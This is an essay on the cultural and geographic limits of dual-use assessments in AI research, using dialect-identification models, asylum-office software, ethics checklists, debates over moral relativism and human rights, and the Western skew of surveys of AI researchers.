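# Cultural and geographic limits of dual-use assessments in AI research, and what culturally competent methods would require

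## What a dual-use assessment is and where a country's circumstances enter it

A dual-use assessment is a procedure for judging how people could misuse a piece of research and how bad the misuse would be. In AI it may be a checklist attached to a conference paper, an ethics review, a survey or a panel of experts. Part of any such judgement depends on the country, including which police force might want the tool, what the law would let it do, and how much people there would mind. Researchers in North America and Europe have written most of the published assessments in AI, and they do not always know these things about other countries.

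Dialect identification is a convenient example. In *Voxlect*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the University of Southern California released models that predict a speaker's likely dialect or regional language from a few seconds of recorded speech, across eleven language groups. Their purpose is benign. Speech recognition makes more mistakes with some dialects than with others, and a company whose recordings have no dialect labels cannot tell which speakers are getting worse service. When Feng and colleagues sorted a recogniser's results on German speech by the dialects their model had guessed, errors were higher for Austrian and Swiss speakers than for speakers from Germany outside North Rhine-Westphalia, and the true labels showed the same pattern.

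The same release contains a model that sorts Tibetan speakers into the Ü-Tsang, Kham and Amdo dialects. The best version classifies 86% of test clips correctly. An operator who already knew that a caller was speaking Tibetan could learn roughly which region the caller came from. Human Rights Watch's *China voice biometric collection threatens privacy* (2017) reports that police in Anhui province had collected 70,000 voice samples by 2015, and that police in Zhengzhou took samples from Uyghur migrants. iFlytek, the designated supplier to the police in Anhui and Xinjiang, also made consumer voice apps and advertised that it could build systems for Tibetan and Uyghur. The police were collecting voices for speaker recognition, which matches a voice to a known individual. Human Rights Watch reported no use of dialect identification, so the link to a tool like Voxlect is conjecture. It is plausible,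 though, because a dialect model would give police some information about people whose voices they do not already hold, whom speaker recognition cannot identify.

Germany's use of dialect recognition is hard to class as simply helpful. Since 2017 the German asylum office has asked applicants whose papers are missing or suspect to describe a picture over the telephone for two or three minutes. Software called DIAS then returns probabilities, for instance 85% Gulf Arabic and 10% Levantine. According to Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026), the office built its language models partly on data bought from the Linguistic Data Consortium, a body of universities, companies and government laboratories hosted by the University of Pennsylvania. The office puts the recognition rate at up to 85%. Linguists doubt that such analyses are reliable, and the categories fit worst for people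 who come from border regions or have lived in several countries.

Researchers who build language technology know it can be misused. *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features* (2020) warns that someone could use dialect recognition to profile individuals, because some dialects are associated with an ethnicity or country of origin. *What Is in a WER?* (2026), on speech recognition for Sudanese Arabic, mentions surveillance in the same sentence as wider access. *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages* (2023) takes the bleakest view, treating a tool for identifying a minority as inseparable from the ability to repress that minority. But such a warning applies equally everywhere, so it is little help to someone deciding whether to release a particular model.

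### Definitions of dual use

EU export law defines a dual-use item as one, including software, that can serve both civil and military purposes. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls* summarises the current regulation, which also covers some non-military uses. Exporters need authorisation for cybersurveillance items that a buyer is likely to use for internal repression.

*The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing* (Hovy and Spruit, 2016) brought the term "dual use" into natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. The paper used it for the harmful unintended consequences of research. One example is the statistical analysis of writing style, which can help trace the origin of a historical text but can also identify an anonymous political dissenter. Another is software that decodes slang, which censors could adopt.

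In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) define dual use more narrowly, as the malicious reuse of research or technology that its makers developed without harmful intent. This excludes a translation system that gets women's jobs wrong, because nobody intended the error, and a system for predicting who will reoffend, because they regard its primary use as already harmful. They object that Hovy and Spruit's wording leaves out malicious reuse. van Miltenburg (2025), in *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, reads the older definition as the wider of the two. Hovy and Spruit's examples support that reading, since a censor acts deliberately even if the researcher never intended censorship. Under the wider definition, van Miltenburg's respondents could list lost jobs and the energy use of data centres as dual-use issues, but the narrower one excludes both.

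Whether the German software counts as dual-use depends on the definition chosen. A civilian office runs it, so it does not meet the military test. If it helps to discredit a genuine refugee, that harm is an unintended consequence in Hovy and Spruit's sense. The office's staff and a rejected applicant would disagree about whether the office is engaged in malicious reuse. Kaffee and colleagues would probably leave the case out, because they exclude penalties that those in power regard as justified.

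The narrow sense of dual use, meaning deliberate misuse, is still more useful for comparing countries, because the misuser is either a government or someone living under a particular one.

### The checklist, and who fills it in

Kaffee and colleagues turned their definition into eight questions. The right-hand column below applies them to a public dialect classifier.

| | What the researcher has to answer | For a dialect classifier |
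|---|---|---|
| C1 | Did you spell out the intended use? | Yes: finding where speech recognition fails |
| C2 | Could companies or government bodies use it for surveillance? | Yes: sorting recorded calls by the speaker's region |
| C3 | Could it have a military application? | Yes: the same sorting, on intercepted calls |
| C4 | Could someone use it to harm or oppress a group, marginalised groups above all? | Yes, wherever dialect marks out such a group |
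| C5 | Could someone use it to manipulate people, for example with disinformation? | Less directly: it can score how local a synthetic voice sounds |
| C6 | Did you draw on your institution or other resources to limit misuse? | A restrictive licence is one such resource, and Feng and colleagues chose one |
| C7 | Did your institution give you ethics training that covered misuse? | Depends on the employer |
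| C8 | Did your institution's ethics board review the work for dual use and approve it? | Seldom, because of how boards define their job |

The harms in C2 to C5 came from a survey whose respondents almost all worked in Europe and North America. Those respondents also named crime, but Kaffee and colleagues dropped it as too broad and partly covered by the other questions. A researcher in a country where telephone fraud is the main worry would have to fit it under C5.

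The table also shows how easy it is to answer yes. The four harm questions cover whether a misuse is possible, but not where it might happen or who might be responsible. European export law is more demanding, since an exporter applying for a licence must name the end-user, the country of destination and the end use. Someone who publishes a model on the internet has no single destination to name, but could at least say which countries they had in mind.

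Researchers normally answer such questions about their own work. Kaffee and colleagues wanted teams to answer the harm questions when choosing a project and again shortly before publication, and they wanted conferences to add the questions to the ethics checklists that authors already complete. They found that, as of 2023, those checklists did not cover dual use. Authors have an interest in the outcome and may never have visited the places where the harm would occur.

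C8 assumes that a university ethics board could take over, but these boards exist to protect research participants, and much NLP research has none. Hovy and Spruit noted that work on existing text collections rarely needs a board's approval. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, report that many boards in the United States decline to review projects whose subject is an algorithm.

Under US federal rules, review boards should disregard the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". In 2022 SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, recommended that boards also consider harm to people outside a study, but it kept this limit. Its report, *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), gives the example of a study of aggression in the younger brothers of juvenile offenders. A board should consider the stigma that the findings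 could bring on such families, but not the chance that the authorities later put them under closer surveillance, which the committee calls speculative. Like that surveillance, deliberate misuse nearly always results from a later decision by someone else, for their own reasons.

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tried to fill this gap by requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) contrasts this with the boards' concern for direct effects on participants. Bernstein and colleagues object that a statement at publication comes too late, after researchers have fixed their data and design. They set up a review at Stanford that takes place before grants are paid out. Applicants describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the world, and a panel of faculty from fields including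 anthropology, medicine and political science sends back comments. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, and dual use was among the issues it raised most often. Its definition of dual use, which Kaffee and colleagues quote, gives mass surveillance by an authoritarian government as the example. The panel therefore most likely had a foreign misuser in mind, while its own members all taught at one university in California.

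### What goes into a harm judgement

One of the researchers who answered van Miltenburg called the question ridiculous, since one could ask it about matches, a hammer or a kitchen sink. This is a fair complaint about a yes-or-no checklist, because a hammer and a nerve agent can both kill. They differ in how much harm they can do, so a harm judgement must cover both whether a use is harmful and how severe the harm is.

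SACHRP describes risk by its probability and its magnitude, and counts both extent and severity under magnitude. Pulling those two apart leaves three quantities: how likely it is that someone misuses the work, how many people the misuse would expose, and how badly each of them would fare. As a first approximation,

expected harm = likelihood × number exposed × severity.

If severity is equal, a 1% chance of a misuse that exposes a million people weighs the same as a certain misuse that exposes ten thousand. Nobody has good enough figures to run this calculation for a dialect classifier, and severity has no natural unit. Some people would also refuse to treat a grave harm to a few as equivalent to a mild harm to many, as the formula can. The formula is useful mainly for locating disagreements, because two reviewers who both call a tool "high risk" may be thinking of different terms in it.

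Place can change the result in three ways, through circumstances, values and authority.

Circumstances are the facts about who could misuse the work and what protects people from that misuse. In 2017, Human Rights Watch reported that Chinese police investigating serious crimes could tap telephones with their superiors' approval and without a court warrant, and that the law obliged companies to give the security agencies technical support. The German asylum office uses the DIAS software only on applicants over 14 whose documents are missing or doubtful. These applicants can contest the result at their hearing but, according to Verfassungsblog, cannot find out how the software reached it. Facts like these mostly affect the likelihood of harm and the number of people exposed. They can also affect severity, since an error does less damage to someone who can get a court to correct it. A reviewer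 in another country may not know these facts but can learn them.

Two panels may agree on all the facts about the German software, including its error rate, how many applicants it affects and what happens to those it contradicts, and still disagree because their values differ. One may consider it a grave intrusion for a state to guess a person's origin from their voice, while the other considers it routine paperwork. More information would not resolve this disagreement, which lies entirely in the severity term. Such differences in values are also hard to observe, because people rating a risk seldom hold the facts fixed. If respondents in one country rate voice surveillance as worse than respondents in another do, they may value privacy more, or their police may behave worse.

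Authority concerns whether the state counts as a protector or as a possible misuser. In 2014 the chairman of iFlytek urged China's legislature to speed up the national voice database to protect national security. Human Rights Watch regards the same database as the danger. The two sides could agree on how likely the police are to use it, but they disagree about whether police use is misuse. A reviewer has to settle that question before estimating the likelihood of misuse. Under C2, the state is a possible misuser, since government bodies are listed among those who might conduct surveillance. Feng and colleagues ask users of Voxlect to respect speakers' privacy and consent and to follow the laws of their own jurisdictions. The second request protects Tibetan or Austrian speakers from police surveillance only where the law restricts it.

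### Cultural competence

Kaffee and colleagues acknowledge that their results show dual use "through a Western lens" and that concerns may differ in other places and societies. They call for studies elsewhere so that the field can develop "culturally competent methods for addressing dual use", a phrase they do not define.

The term "cultural competence" comes from health and social care in the United States. Its best-known definition is from a 1989 Georgetown University monograph by Terry Cross and colleagues on mental-health services for children from ethnic minorities. They defined it as the set of behaviours, attitudes and policies that lets a professional or an agency work effectively across cultures. Because this definition covers agencies and their policies as well as individuals, we can ask whether a method is competent, as well as whether the people applying it mean well. In dual-use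 assessment, competence means being able to work soundly with people whose language, norms and circumstances differ from the assessor's own. Circumstances are easy to overlook, since a panel can scrupulously respect Tibetan culture while knowing nothing about Chinese wiretapping law.

In 1998 the American physicians Melanie Tervalon and Jann Murray-García proposed "cultural humility" as an alternative to "cultural competence" in health care. They argued that competence sounds like a body of knowledge one can finish learning, whereas clinicians need to keep examining their own assumptions and their power over patients. The Māori nurse Irihapeti Ramsden developed another alternative in New Zealand, cultural safety, in which the person receiving care judges whether it is safe. Under that approach, Tibetan speakers would judge whether releasing a Tibetan dialect model was safe.

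## Arguments about whether harm should be judged differently in different countries

Tibetan speakers and the Chinese police would probably disagree about whether a public Tibetan dialect model is dangerous. People in different places probably do judge harm differently to some degree. This factual claim is easily confused with the moral claim that an assessment should follow the judgement of the place where the harm would fall, which needs its own argument.

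### Why disagreement does not settle the matter

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines descriptive relativism as the factual claim that societies disagree deeply about morals and that these disagreements matter more than the agreements. Metaethical relativism is the further claim that a moral judgement is true or justified only relative to some group's traditions or convictions. Neither claim establishes how people should act. Two societies can disagree because one of them is wrong, and if moral truth is relative, "people ought to be tolerant" may be true in one society and false in another, so it cannot serve as a general reason to defer to another society's judgement.

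The philosopher David Wong tried to connect relativism with tolerance by adding the principle that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. If another society restricts its press for the good of the community, outsiders may have no argument that its members would have to accept. But the principle only restricts interference, and a researcher who keeps a dialect model private does not interfere with the Chinese police by declining to help them. If anything, publishing the model interferes with Tibetan speakers, and she would have to justify it to them.

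Showing that cultures hold different basic values is harder than it looks. *Glocalization of bioethics* (2022) retells an example from the philosopher James Rachels, in which one people ate their dead and another buried them, both out of respect. David Wong explains in *Descriptive relativism* (1998) that differing moral beliefs may come from applying the same values in different conditions. He also gives the relativist's reply that this explanation cannot account for disputes over eating animals or the moral status of the foetus.

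A reviewer can accept, without being a relativist, that people fear voice surveillance more in countries where the police need no warrant. She has to choose between values only when the facts are the same and people still judge the harm differently.

Local people are worth asking in either case, because they often know more about their own police and would bear the risk. But their knowledge only makes their opinion a form of evidence, which other evidence can outweigh. Bearing the risk is a reason to ask the people exposed, who may be a small minority of the country.

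### Whether researchers need to judge uses at all

If scientists could ignore what others do with their work, nobody would need to decide whose standard of harm they should apply. One respondent to Kaffee and colleagues' survey wrote "Please don't ruin science." Such remarks may reflect a view that Douglas (2014) examines in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*. Scientific isolationism, as he calls it, holds that people may decide what research to do or publish without morally appraising its likely uses. It differs from the view that governments should leave scientists free, because scientists who face no legal restrictions must still decide what to research and publish.

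Douglas compares knowledge to other tools. Most people expect arms manufacturers to consider misuse, and expect the same of firms selling cleaning products that can be used to make illicit drugs. Since knowledge is also a tool, anyone who wants to exempt it needs to explain why. One argument, that knowledge is valuable in itself, would make its uses irrelevant only if this value nearly always outweighed everything else. In that case, society should fund hospitals only to the extent that they advance science.

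Another argument is that nobody can predict how others will use a discovery. Douglas replies that misuse is more likely when there is a clear route from a result to a weapon and a group is known to want that weapon. A government deciding whether to let firms arm rebels in a foreign civil war also faces much uncertainty, but few people think it may therefore ignore what the rebels might do.

Individual researchers can also argue that if they hold back, someone else will publish. Douglas points to the scientists who made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 they and others agreed to stop such work for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, although any of them could have broken it. A year may be long enough to prepare new rules or defences. He adds that a scientist may have reason not to join in collective wrongdoing, even if her own contribution makes no difference.

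Douglas finds more merit in an argument from the division of moral labour. A defence lawyer serves her client and leaves the justice of the outcome to the courts. Scientists might likewise pursue the truth and leave the assessment of uses to expert bodies, which would avoid duplicated effort and put the work in better-qualified hands. Douglas has two objections. The arrangement excuses scientists only if the other bodies do their part, and he found that for many kinds of research they did not. Even if they did, scientists would need little effort to make a quick check in the rare cases where the danger is clear and severe. So isolationism holds, at most, for the majority of research, which does not include the cases that raise a dual-use problem.

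The first of these objections is stronger across borders. If a researcher in California relies on the proper authorities to deal with misuse of a Tibetan dialect model, those authorities are, in practice, in China and include the police, who could misuse the model themselves.

### Harms that nearly everyone condemns

The case against judging harm differently in different countries is strongest for mass-casualty weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *When All Research Is Dual Use*, a 2022 essay by Sam Weiss Evans, describes what happened when researchers at an American drug company set their software to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. In under six hours it produced 40,000 that were probably lethal, including the nerve agent VX. Assessors don't need to consult local panels to know that using them would be terrible, and more than 190 states have joined the Chemical Weapons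 Convention. Large-scale fraud is similar, since governments that agree on little else prosecute it. If a survey found that people in one country rated nerve gas as a mild harm, the most likely explanation would be a translation error. Mistakes about these harms can also do great damage, and a rule that allowed local exceptions would give an excuse to anyone looking for one.

This argument seems right about how bad the harm is, but it doesn't address how many people would suffer it. *Dual-use decision making* (Nicholas Evans, 2015) starts from the usual method of multiplying likelihood by harm, and argues that both benefits and harms depend on institutions outside the laboratory. Defenders of the H5N1 experiments said the work would help to make vaccines. But vaccines protect people only if someone makes enough of them and delivers them, and Evans raises the concern that they might not reach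 the developing countries where pandemic strains are most likely to arise.

In a hypothetical case, a released virus would reach everybody in two countries of equal size, but a vaccine protects 80% of people in the first country and 10% in the second. That leaves 20% of the first population unprotected and 90% of the second. If likelihood and severity are equal, the expected harm is four and a half times as great in the second country. People in the two countries could therefore agree about how bad the disease is and still reasonably disagree about whether to publish the experiment. The same applies to fraud, because a theft that a bank refunds within a week does less damage than one that permanently empties a family's savings.

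Evans denies that his account amounts to moral relativism, and he is correct, because the differences between countries here are differences of circumstance. A reviewer can apply the same standard of harm everywhere, but has to find out about vaccine supplies and bank refunds abroad, and perhaps about working conditions in laboratories, which Louise Bezuidenhout studied in her fieldwork in Africa.

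The agreement is also less solid than it first appears. Some of the physicists who worked on the atomic bomb thought it might deter war, and several governments still keep nuclear weapons for that reason. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons but secretly ran a huge programme to make them. There has never been this much agreement about surveillance or the treatment of minorities, which are the main concerns of dual-use assessments in NLP.

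### Human rights and local content

Human rights are the usual candidate for a common standard on these contested harms. In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) object that research on AI ethics comes mostly from Western institutions, which build their own values, without saying so, into systems used worldwide. They want the values stated openly and drawn from human rights, and they cite support for human rights in African, Islamic, Confucian and Western thought. The committee that drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights included representatives of China, Chile, India, Lebanon and the Soviet Union, and anti-colonial movements later invoked human rights to resist outside interference.

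Prabhakaran and colleagues treat respect for rights as necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI, and they accept that some collective goods fit badly into the language of rights. They also borrow the phrase "relative universality" from the political scientist Jack Donnelly, who sees human rights as a minimal response to the threats that modern institutions pose to human dignity. This is a fairly good answer to the charge that rights are Western. A police voice database is a modern threat in any country, and a Tibetan speaker can want protection from it even if no old text mentions privacy.

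Human rights are least definite on the questions people disagree about most. The Universal Declaration forbids "arbitrary" interference with privacy, but it also allows legal limits on rights for public order and the general welfare in a democratic society. Any police force will say its interference is not arbitrary. Coeckelbergh (2025), a philosopher in Vienna, reports the same difficulty with dignity, which people have cited both for and against robots that care for the elderly. Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, argues that the Declaration cannot replace ethics, and Mathias Risse of Harvard University denies that human rights are an "escape hatch" from unresolved philosophical questions.

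Rights work better as a minimum standard, meaning a short list of harms, taken from human rights law, that no local approval can excuse. The list would include torture, arbitrary imprisonment and punishing people for their ethnicity. It leaves much undecided about how to judge other harms. *Glocalization of bioethics* cites earlier writers on international ethics review who proposed a similar threshold.

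One view is that harm should be judged differently in different communities. Charles Ess and Rafael Capurro, whose work Coeckelbergh discusses, held that cultures share some core values but interpret them differently, and have to find common ground through dialogue. David Wong's later theory is stricter, allowing more than one true morality only within limits set by human needs. On his account, true moralities often share values such as individual rights and social utility but rank them differently. One community could then put catching kidnappers above the privacy of telephone calls, and another could do the reverse, without either being mistaken.

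African writers want to add new values to the list as well as reorder it. *Whose responsibility* (2026), a review of African scholarship on responsible AI, reports that global frameworks leave out *Ubuntu*, which stresses humanity and interconnectedness, and *Umunna*, which centres on family and social systems. These frameworks present privacy and transparency as universal, although these principles often come from Western liberal thought.

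A reviewer who followed *Ubuntu* could count damage to the ties between people as a harm in itself. The formula for expected harm has no term for such damage, which could occur if speakers of a minority dialect stop talking freely to relatives because police may be sorting the calls. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) raises a related problem, hermeneutical injustice, in which people suffer a wrong that they cannot express in the prevailing concepts. A fixed list of harms written on another continent is liable to miss such wrongs.

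*A preliminary consequential evaluation of the roles of cultures*, a paper from Hong Kong, is sceptical about reasoning from traditions in this way. It argues that even if Confucianism and *Ubuntu* do prize harmony and relationships, this would not show that the West should learn from them, and that human rights are better justified by their consequences. The first point is sound, and it applies equally to values defended mainly on the grounds that Europeans have long held them. The second does not settle the dispute, because people still have to agree on which consequences are bad.

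Reviewers can sometimes agree on a decision without settling these arguments. Royer (2020) summarises a paper which argues that misunderstanding and mistrust between cultures are often a greater obstacle to cooperation over AI than fundamental differences, and that practical questions are easier to agree on than abstract values. For example, two reviewers might both want to withhold the Tibetan model, one because of a right to privacy and the other because of the harm to families.

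### Who speaks for a country

In *Cultural Differences as Excuses* (2020), the Hong Kong philosopher Pak-Hang Wong describes how a malign actor can use local culture as cover by claiming that the culture does not value privacy, or that it holds a conflicting value, such as a belief that state intervention is good. According to Coeckelbergh, Wong also faults the human rights approach for taking too little account of culture. Cao, in the *Hastings Law Journal*, argues that cultural exceptions "whittle away the very principle of human rights". Women lose the most from these exceptions, because many practices that deny them freedom are defended as tradition.

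Judging harm by majority opinion, even when that opinion is reported accurately, can understate the danger to a minority. *Exploring LGBTQ+ Bias in Generative AI Answers* (2024) examined what chatbots said about LGBTQ+ issues in different national and religious contexts. It classed an answer as relativist if the chatbot stressed that opinions vary with culture and urged respect for the variation, and as closer to a human rights approach if the chatbot's support stayed the same everywhere. A reviewer might apply the same relativist reasoning to a tool that guesses people's sexual orientation from their writing. The reviewer would then rate misuse of the tool as less harmful in a country that imprisons gay people, because fewer people there would object, even though gay people there have the most to fear from it.

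Writers in India and Latin America have made power central to their arguments about AI, but few of them conclude that each government should set its own standard. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021) draws on 36 interviews and a study of how organisations use algorithms in India. It finds that data there is not always reliable, that developers appear to follow double standards, and that people aspire to AI without questioning it. It warns that adapting fairness measures to India could be mere "window dressing" when the models are so distant from oppressed communities. A national review panel could be distant from them too, since if its members all come from ministries and leading universities in Delhi, they may know little more about the life of a poor rural family than a panel in California does.

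*Ethics for the majority world* (2022), by the Mexican scholar Paola Ricaurte, describes the dominant form of AI as a force for violence across the world that extracts data from people, governs them by algorithm and displaces responsibility for what happens to them. Yet her later paper, *Algorithmic Assemblages of Power* (Ricaurte Quijano, 2025), puts human rights at the centre of AI governance. A person can therefore reject Western control of AI without wanting to replace it with whatever national governments call their values.

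Suspicion of power applies to powerful actors in every country. Okolo and Raji (2026) argue that Western states and companies dominate the rules for AI and often push aside the priorities of the Global Majority, the countries outside the West where most people live. Coeckelbergh observes that the United States and the European Union talk about human rights as they compete with China, while China emphasises social stability. So a reviewer should ask who is proposing a standard and what they gain by it. She will then know whom to distrust, but she still needs an account of which harms count. Ricaurte Quijano returns to rights for this account, and it is hard to see what else could provide it.

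### When a government and a minority disagree

Kaffee and colleagues tried to account for power in their definition of dual use. They define harm as the negative effects that members of a group perceive, so what counts as harm varies by place. Swiss German speakers, for example, may see nothing wrong with a dialect classifier that Tibetan speakers fear. Kaffee and colleagues also distinguish sanction, which is violence that those in power perceive as justified, from violence in a narrower sense, which is harm "without leave". A government's penalty for breaking rules on the use of technology is an example of sanction. Their definition of harm focuses on violence in the narrower sense rather than sanction.

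Some such exclusion is necessary. A fraudster whom the police catch through speaker recognition perceives a harm, so if perceived harm were enough, every such arrest would count as a malicious use of the technology.

But the definition relies on the affected group to identify a harm and then leaves the powerful to decide whether it counts. Suppose the Chinese police began sorting telephone calls by Tibetan dialect. Tibetan speakers would perceive a harm, and the government would regard it as justified. Under the literal definition, this would be a sanction and not dual use. The checklist in the same paper suggests that such surveillance should count, since its questions cover surveillance by government bodies and the oppression of marginalised groups. The checklist is the better guide, because the literal definition would allow a government to turn violence into sanction by passing a law,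 without changing anything for the callers.

Relying on the group's perception can miss harms that its members do not know about. People fooled by a disinformation campaign do not perceive the harm, and neither do people who do not know that the police are sorting their calls. Their answers are much more informative once someone has explained what the tool does.

Neither side's word should be final. When a government says a use is justified, a reviewer can ask what the government is punishing people for, whether they can contest the result, and whether the measure falls on a whole group regardless of what its members have done. The fraudster's arrest could pass easily. Singling out every Tibetan caller for police attention would fail, whatever the government thought of it, and a reviewer would not need a theory of Chinese culture to conclude this.

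Germany's use of dialect software on asylum seekers is harder to judge, because applicants can contest the result but cannot find out how the software produced it. Assessors should give substantial weight to the judgement of the communities concerned, including refugees.

A model that anyone can download from the internet is available in every country at once. People in Vienna may consider it harmless while people in Lhasa consider it dangerous, so the researcher publishing it needs a rule for combining their judgments. Sometimes she can avoid the conflict by releasing only some of her models. The Tibetan classifier in Voxlect is a separate model from the German one, so its makers could have published the German model and withheld the Tibetan one.

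## Surveys of AI researchers: who answered and what the missing countries cost

A researcher who wants to combine the judgements of people in Vienna and Lhasa first has to collect them. The easiest people to ask are other AI researchers, whose email addresses are on their papers. From April to June 2022, Kaffee and colleagues advertised an anonymous questionnaire about dual use to them on Twitter, on professional mailing lists and in three Reddit communities. Of the 256 participants, 48 finished. Most of the others stopped after the opening questions about themselves, and the team discarded their answers. Three of the 48 worked in Asia and one in Africa.

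Among those 48 people, 77% called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. When asked what they did to prevent misuse, 31.8% said they did nothing. Another 22.7% tried to choose tasks they thought nobody would misuse, but did not explain how they recognised such tasks. Just over a third felt positive about the support they got from their institutions.

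The 77% represents only 37 of the 48 respondents. If those 48 had been a random sample of the field, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from 63% to 87%. But the sample was not random, because people who care about misuse are more likely to finish a questionnaire on it, as Kaffee and colleagues acknowledge. If none of the 208 people who dropped out thought dual use important, the share among everyone who took part would be 14%, and if all of them did, it would be 96%. Neither extreme is likely, but the true figure is probably below 77%.

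The discarded answers may still show whether participants in Asia and Africa quit the survey more often than others or rarely started it, if those who quit had already said where they worked. Kaffee and colleagues suspect that few started it, since they attribute the low number of responses from these regions to the location and professional networks of the project's leaders.

### Who answered the other surveys

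The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for NLP, later asked each of its special interest groups to report on dual use. In October 2024, van Miltenburg sent questions to the group for language generation, which has 400 to 500 people on its mailing list, and 23 replied. To keep the survey short, he did not ask about the respondents themselves, so the countries they worked in are unknown.

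Michael, Holtzman and colleagues ran a larger survey, the NLP Community Metasurvey, in May and June 2022 and reported the results in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). To recruit respondents, they emailed the society's members, handed out stickers at its conference in Dublin, wrote personally to senior authors, posted on Twitter and the Chinese platform WeChat, and promised $10 to charity for every completed survey. They sought people who had co-authored at least two papers at the society's venues in the previous three years. About 6,300 people qualified, and 327 of them answered.

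The United States accounted for 58% of these respondents but 35% of the society's members. Asia and the Pacific accounted for 8% of respondents and 26% of members. China had 3% of respondents and 9% of members, India 1% and 5%, and Japan 0.8% and 5%. Michael and colleagues suspect that their reliance on Twitter and personal contacts caused the imbalance. More respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter, which China blocks, than through any other channel.

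For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London wrote to researchers directly instead of recruiting them through social media. They took names from AI papers on the preprint site arXiv, invited 99,516 authors in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Of the 3,765 people who named a country, 25% worked in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8% in China.

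O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Of those invited, 5.3% (5,318 people) completed it, and the team analysed answers from 4.3% (4,260). They cite a standard formula that counts partial answers as responses, so 7.6% is not exactly a mistake, but a reader could easily take it for the completion rate.

Despite its size, the sample also had few people from most low- and middle-income countries. It included 714 people in 47 of these countries, or 17% of the total, but 60% of them worked in China or India. That leaves about 286 people across the other 45 countries, an average of about six per country. The questionnaire was available only in English, and the invitations went only to people who had published in English.

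Recent surveys of specialists are no broader. For *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) contacted 454 people found through Google Scholar and social networks, and 54 answered. Of those, 91% worked in Europe or North America. None worked in Africa or Latin America, although the questionnaire offered both as options. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) recruited 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, mainly through one international conference, and 91% of them also worked in Europe or North America.

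### Where the skew comes from

A survey may have few respondents in Asia because people there ignored the invitation, or because they never received one. A team that surveys a fixed list of conference authors can look up those who did not reply and compare them with those who did. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) made this comparison for a 2016 survey. Of those who answered, 30.5% had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 34.3% of those who did not answer, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

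*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found a similar result in a later survey, where 39% of respondents and 43% of non-respondents held a first degree from Asia. A second comparison in that paper shows a clear gap, 14% against 29%, so refusal is sometimes part of the explanation. Still, in two of the three comparisons, authors who had studied in Asia answered nearly as often as everyone else once invited.

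A sampling frame is the list or channel through which a survey team finds its respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues could not find a ready-made list of AI researchers, so they built one from arXiv. Different lists give very different pictures of the field. The United States accounts for 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), 25% of the London respondents who named a country, and nearly half of all research on bias in AI.

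This last figure comes from *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), which examined who wrote 692 papers on AI bias. First authors in the United States wrote 48.7% of the papers, and those in India wrote 20 papers. The concentration was greatest in general work on fairness, which supplies definitions and tests to the rest of the field. The American share of that work was 58.3% and the Chinese share was 1.3%, although China led 17.2% of the papers on bias in language models. These figures cover research on bias, not misuse, and depend on which databases the team searched. But even a perfectly representative survey of these first authors would draw about half its respondents from the United States.

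Country of residence is also an imperfect guide to what a respondent knows. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports both residence and origin for about 540 AI researchers. Although 49% came from Asia, only 18% lived there. Someone who grew up in Chengdu and now works in California may well know more about Chinese policing than her American colleagues do, but a table of residence would count her only as American-based. She may also have left fifteen years ago, and people who emigrate can differ politically from those who stay. The distinction hardly matters for Africa, because only four of the researchers came from there and one still lived there.

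### What weighting can repair

Pollsters often correct a lopsided sample by weighting, which means counting some answers more and others less until the sample matches a known population. A group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If the ACL's membership is the population, the Metasurvey needs these weights:

| | Share of respondents | Share of members | Weight |
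|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 58% | 35% | 0.60 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 8% | 26% | 3.25 |
| Everywhere else | 34% | 39% | 1.15 |

Each answer from Asia and the Pacific now counts more than five times as much as an American one. This has a price, because about 26 people now speak for a quarter of the field, and the result depends heavily on who those 26 happened to be. The effective sample size measures the loss. It is the number of equally weighted answers that would give the same precision:

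effective size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights).

Since these weights average 1, the calculation comes to

327 ÷ (0.58 × 0.60² + 0.08 × 3.25² + 0.34 × 1.15²) ≈ 217.

The correction reduces the survey's effective sample size by a third, which raises the margin of error on an evenly split question from about 5.4 to 6.6 percentage points. This loss of precision is acceptable if the correction makes the result more accurate.

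Michael and colleagues asked whether a model trained only on text could, in some non-trivial sense, understand language. Overall, 51% of respondents agreed, with 61% agreeing in the United States and 31% in Europe. For the total to reach 51%, agreement outside the United States must have averaged about 37%. If Americans made up 35% of the sample, as they do of the society, overall agreement would fall to roughly 46%, turning a narrow majority into a minority. This rough calculation treats everyone outside the United States as one group, and the shift is smaller than the margin of error. Even so, the 51% partly reflects how many Americans answered.

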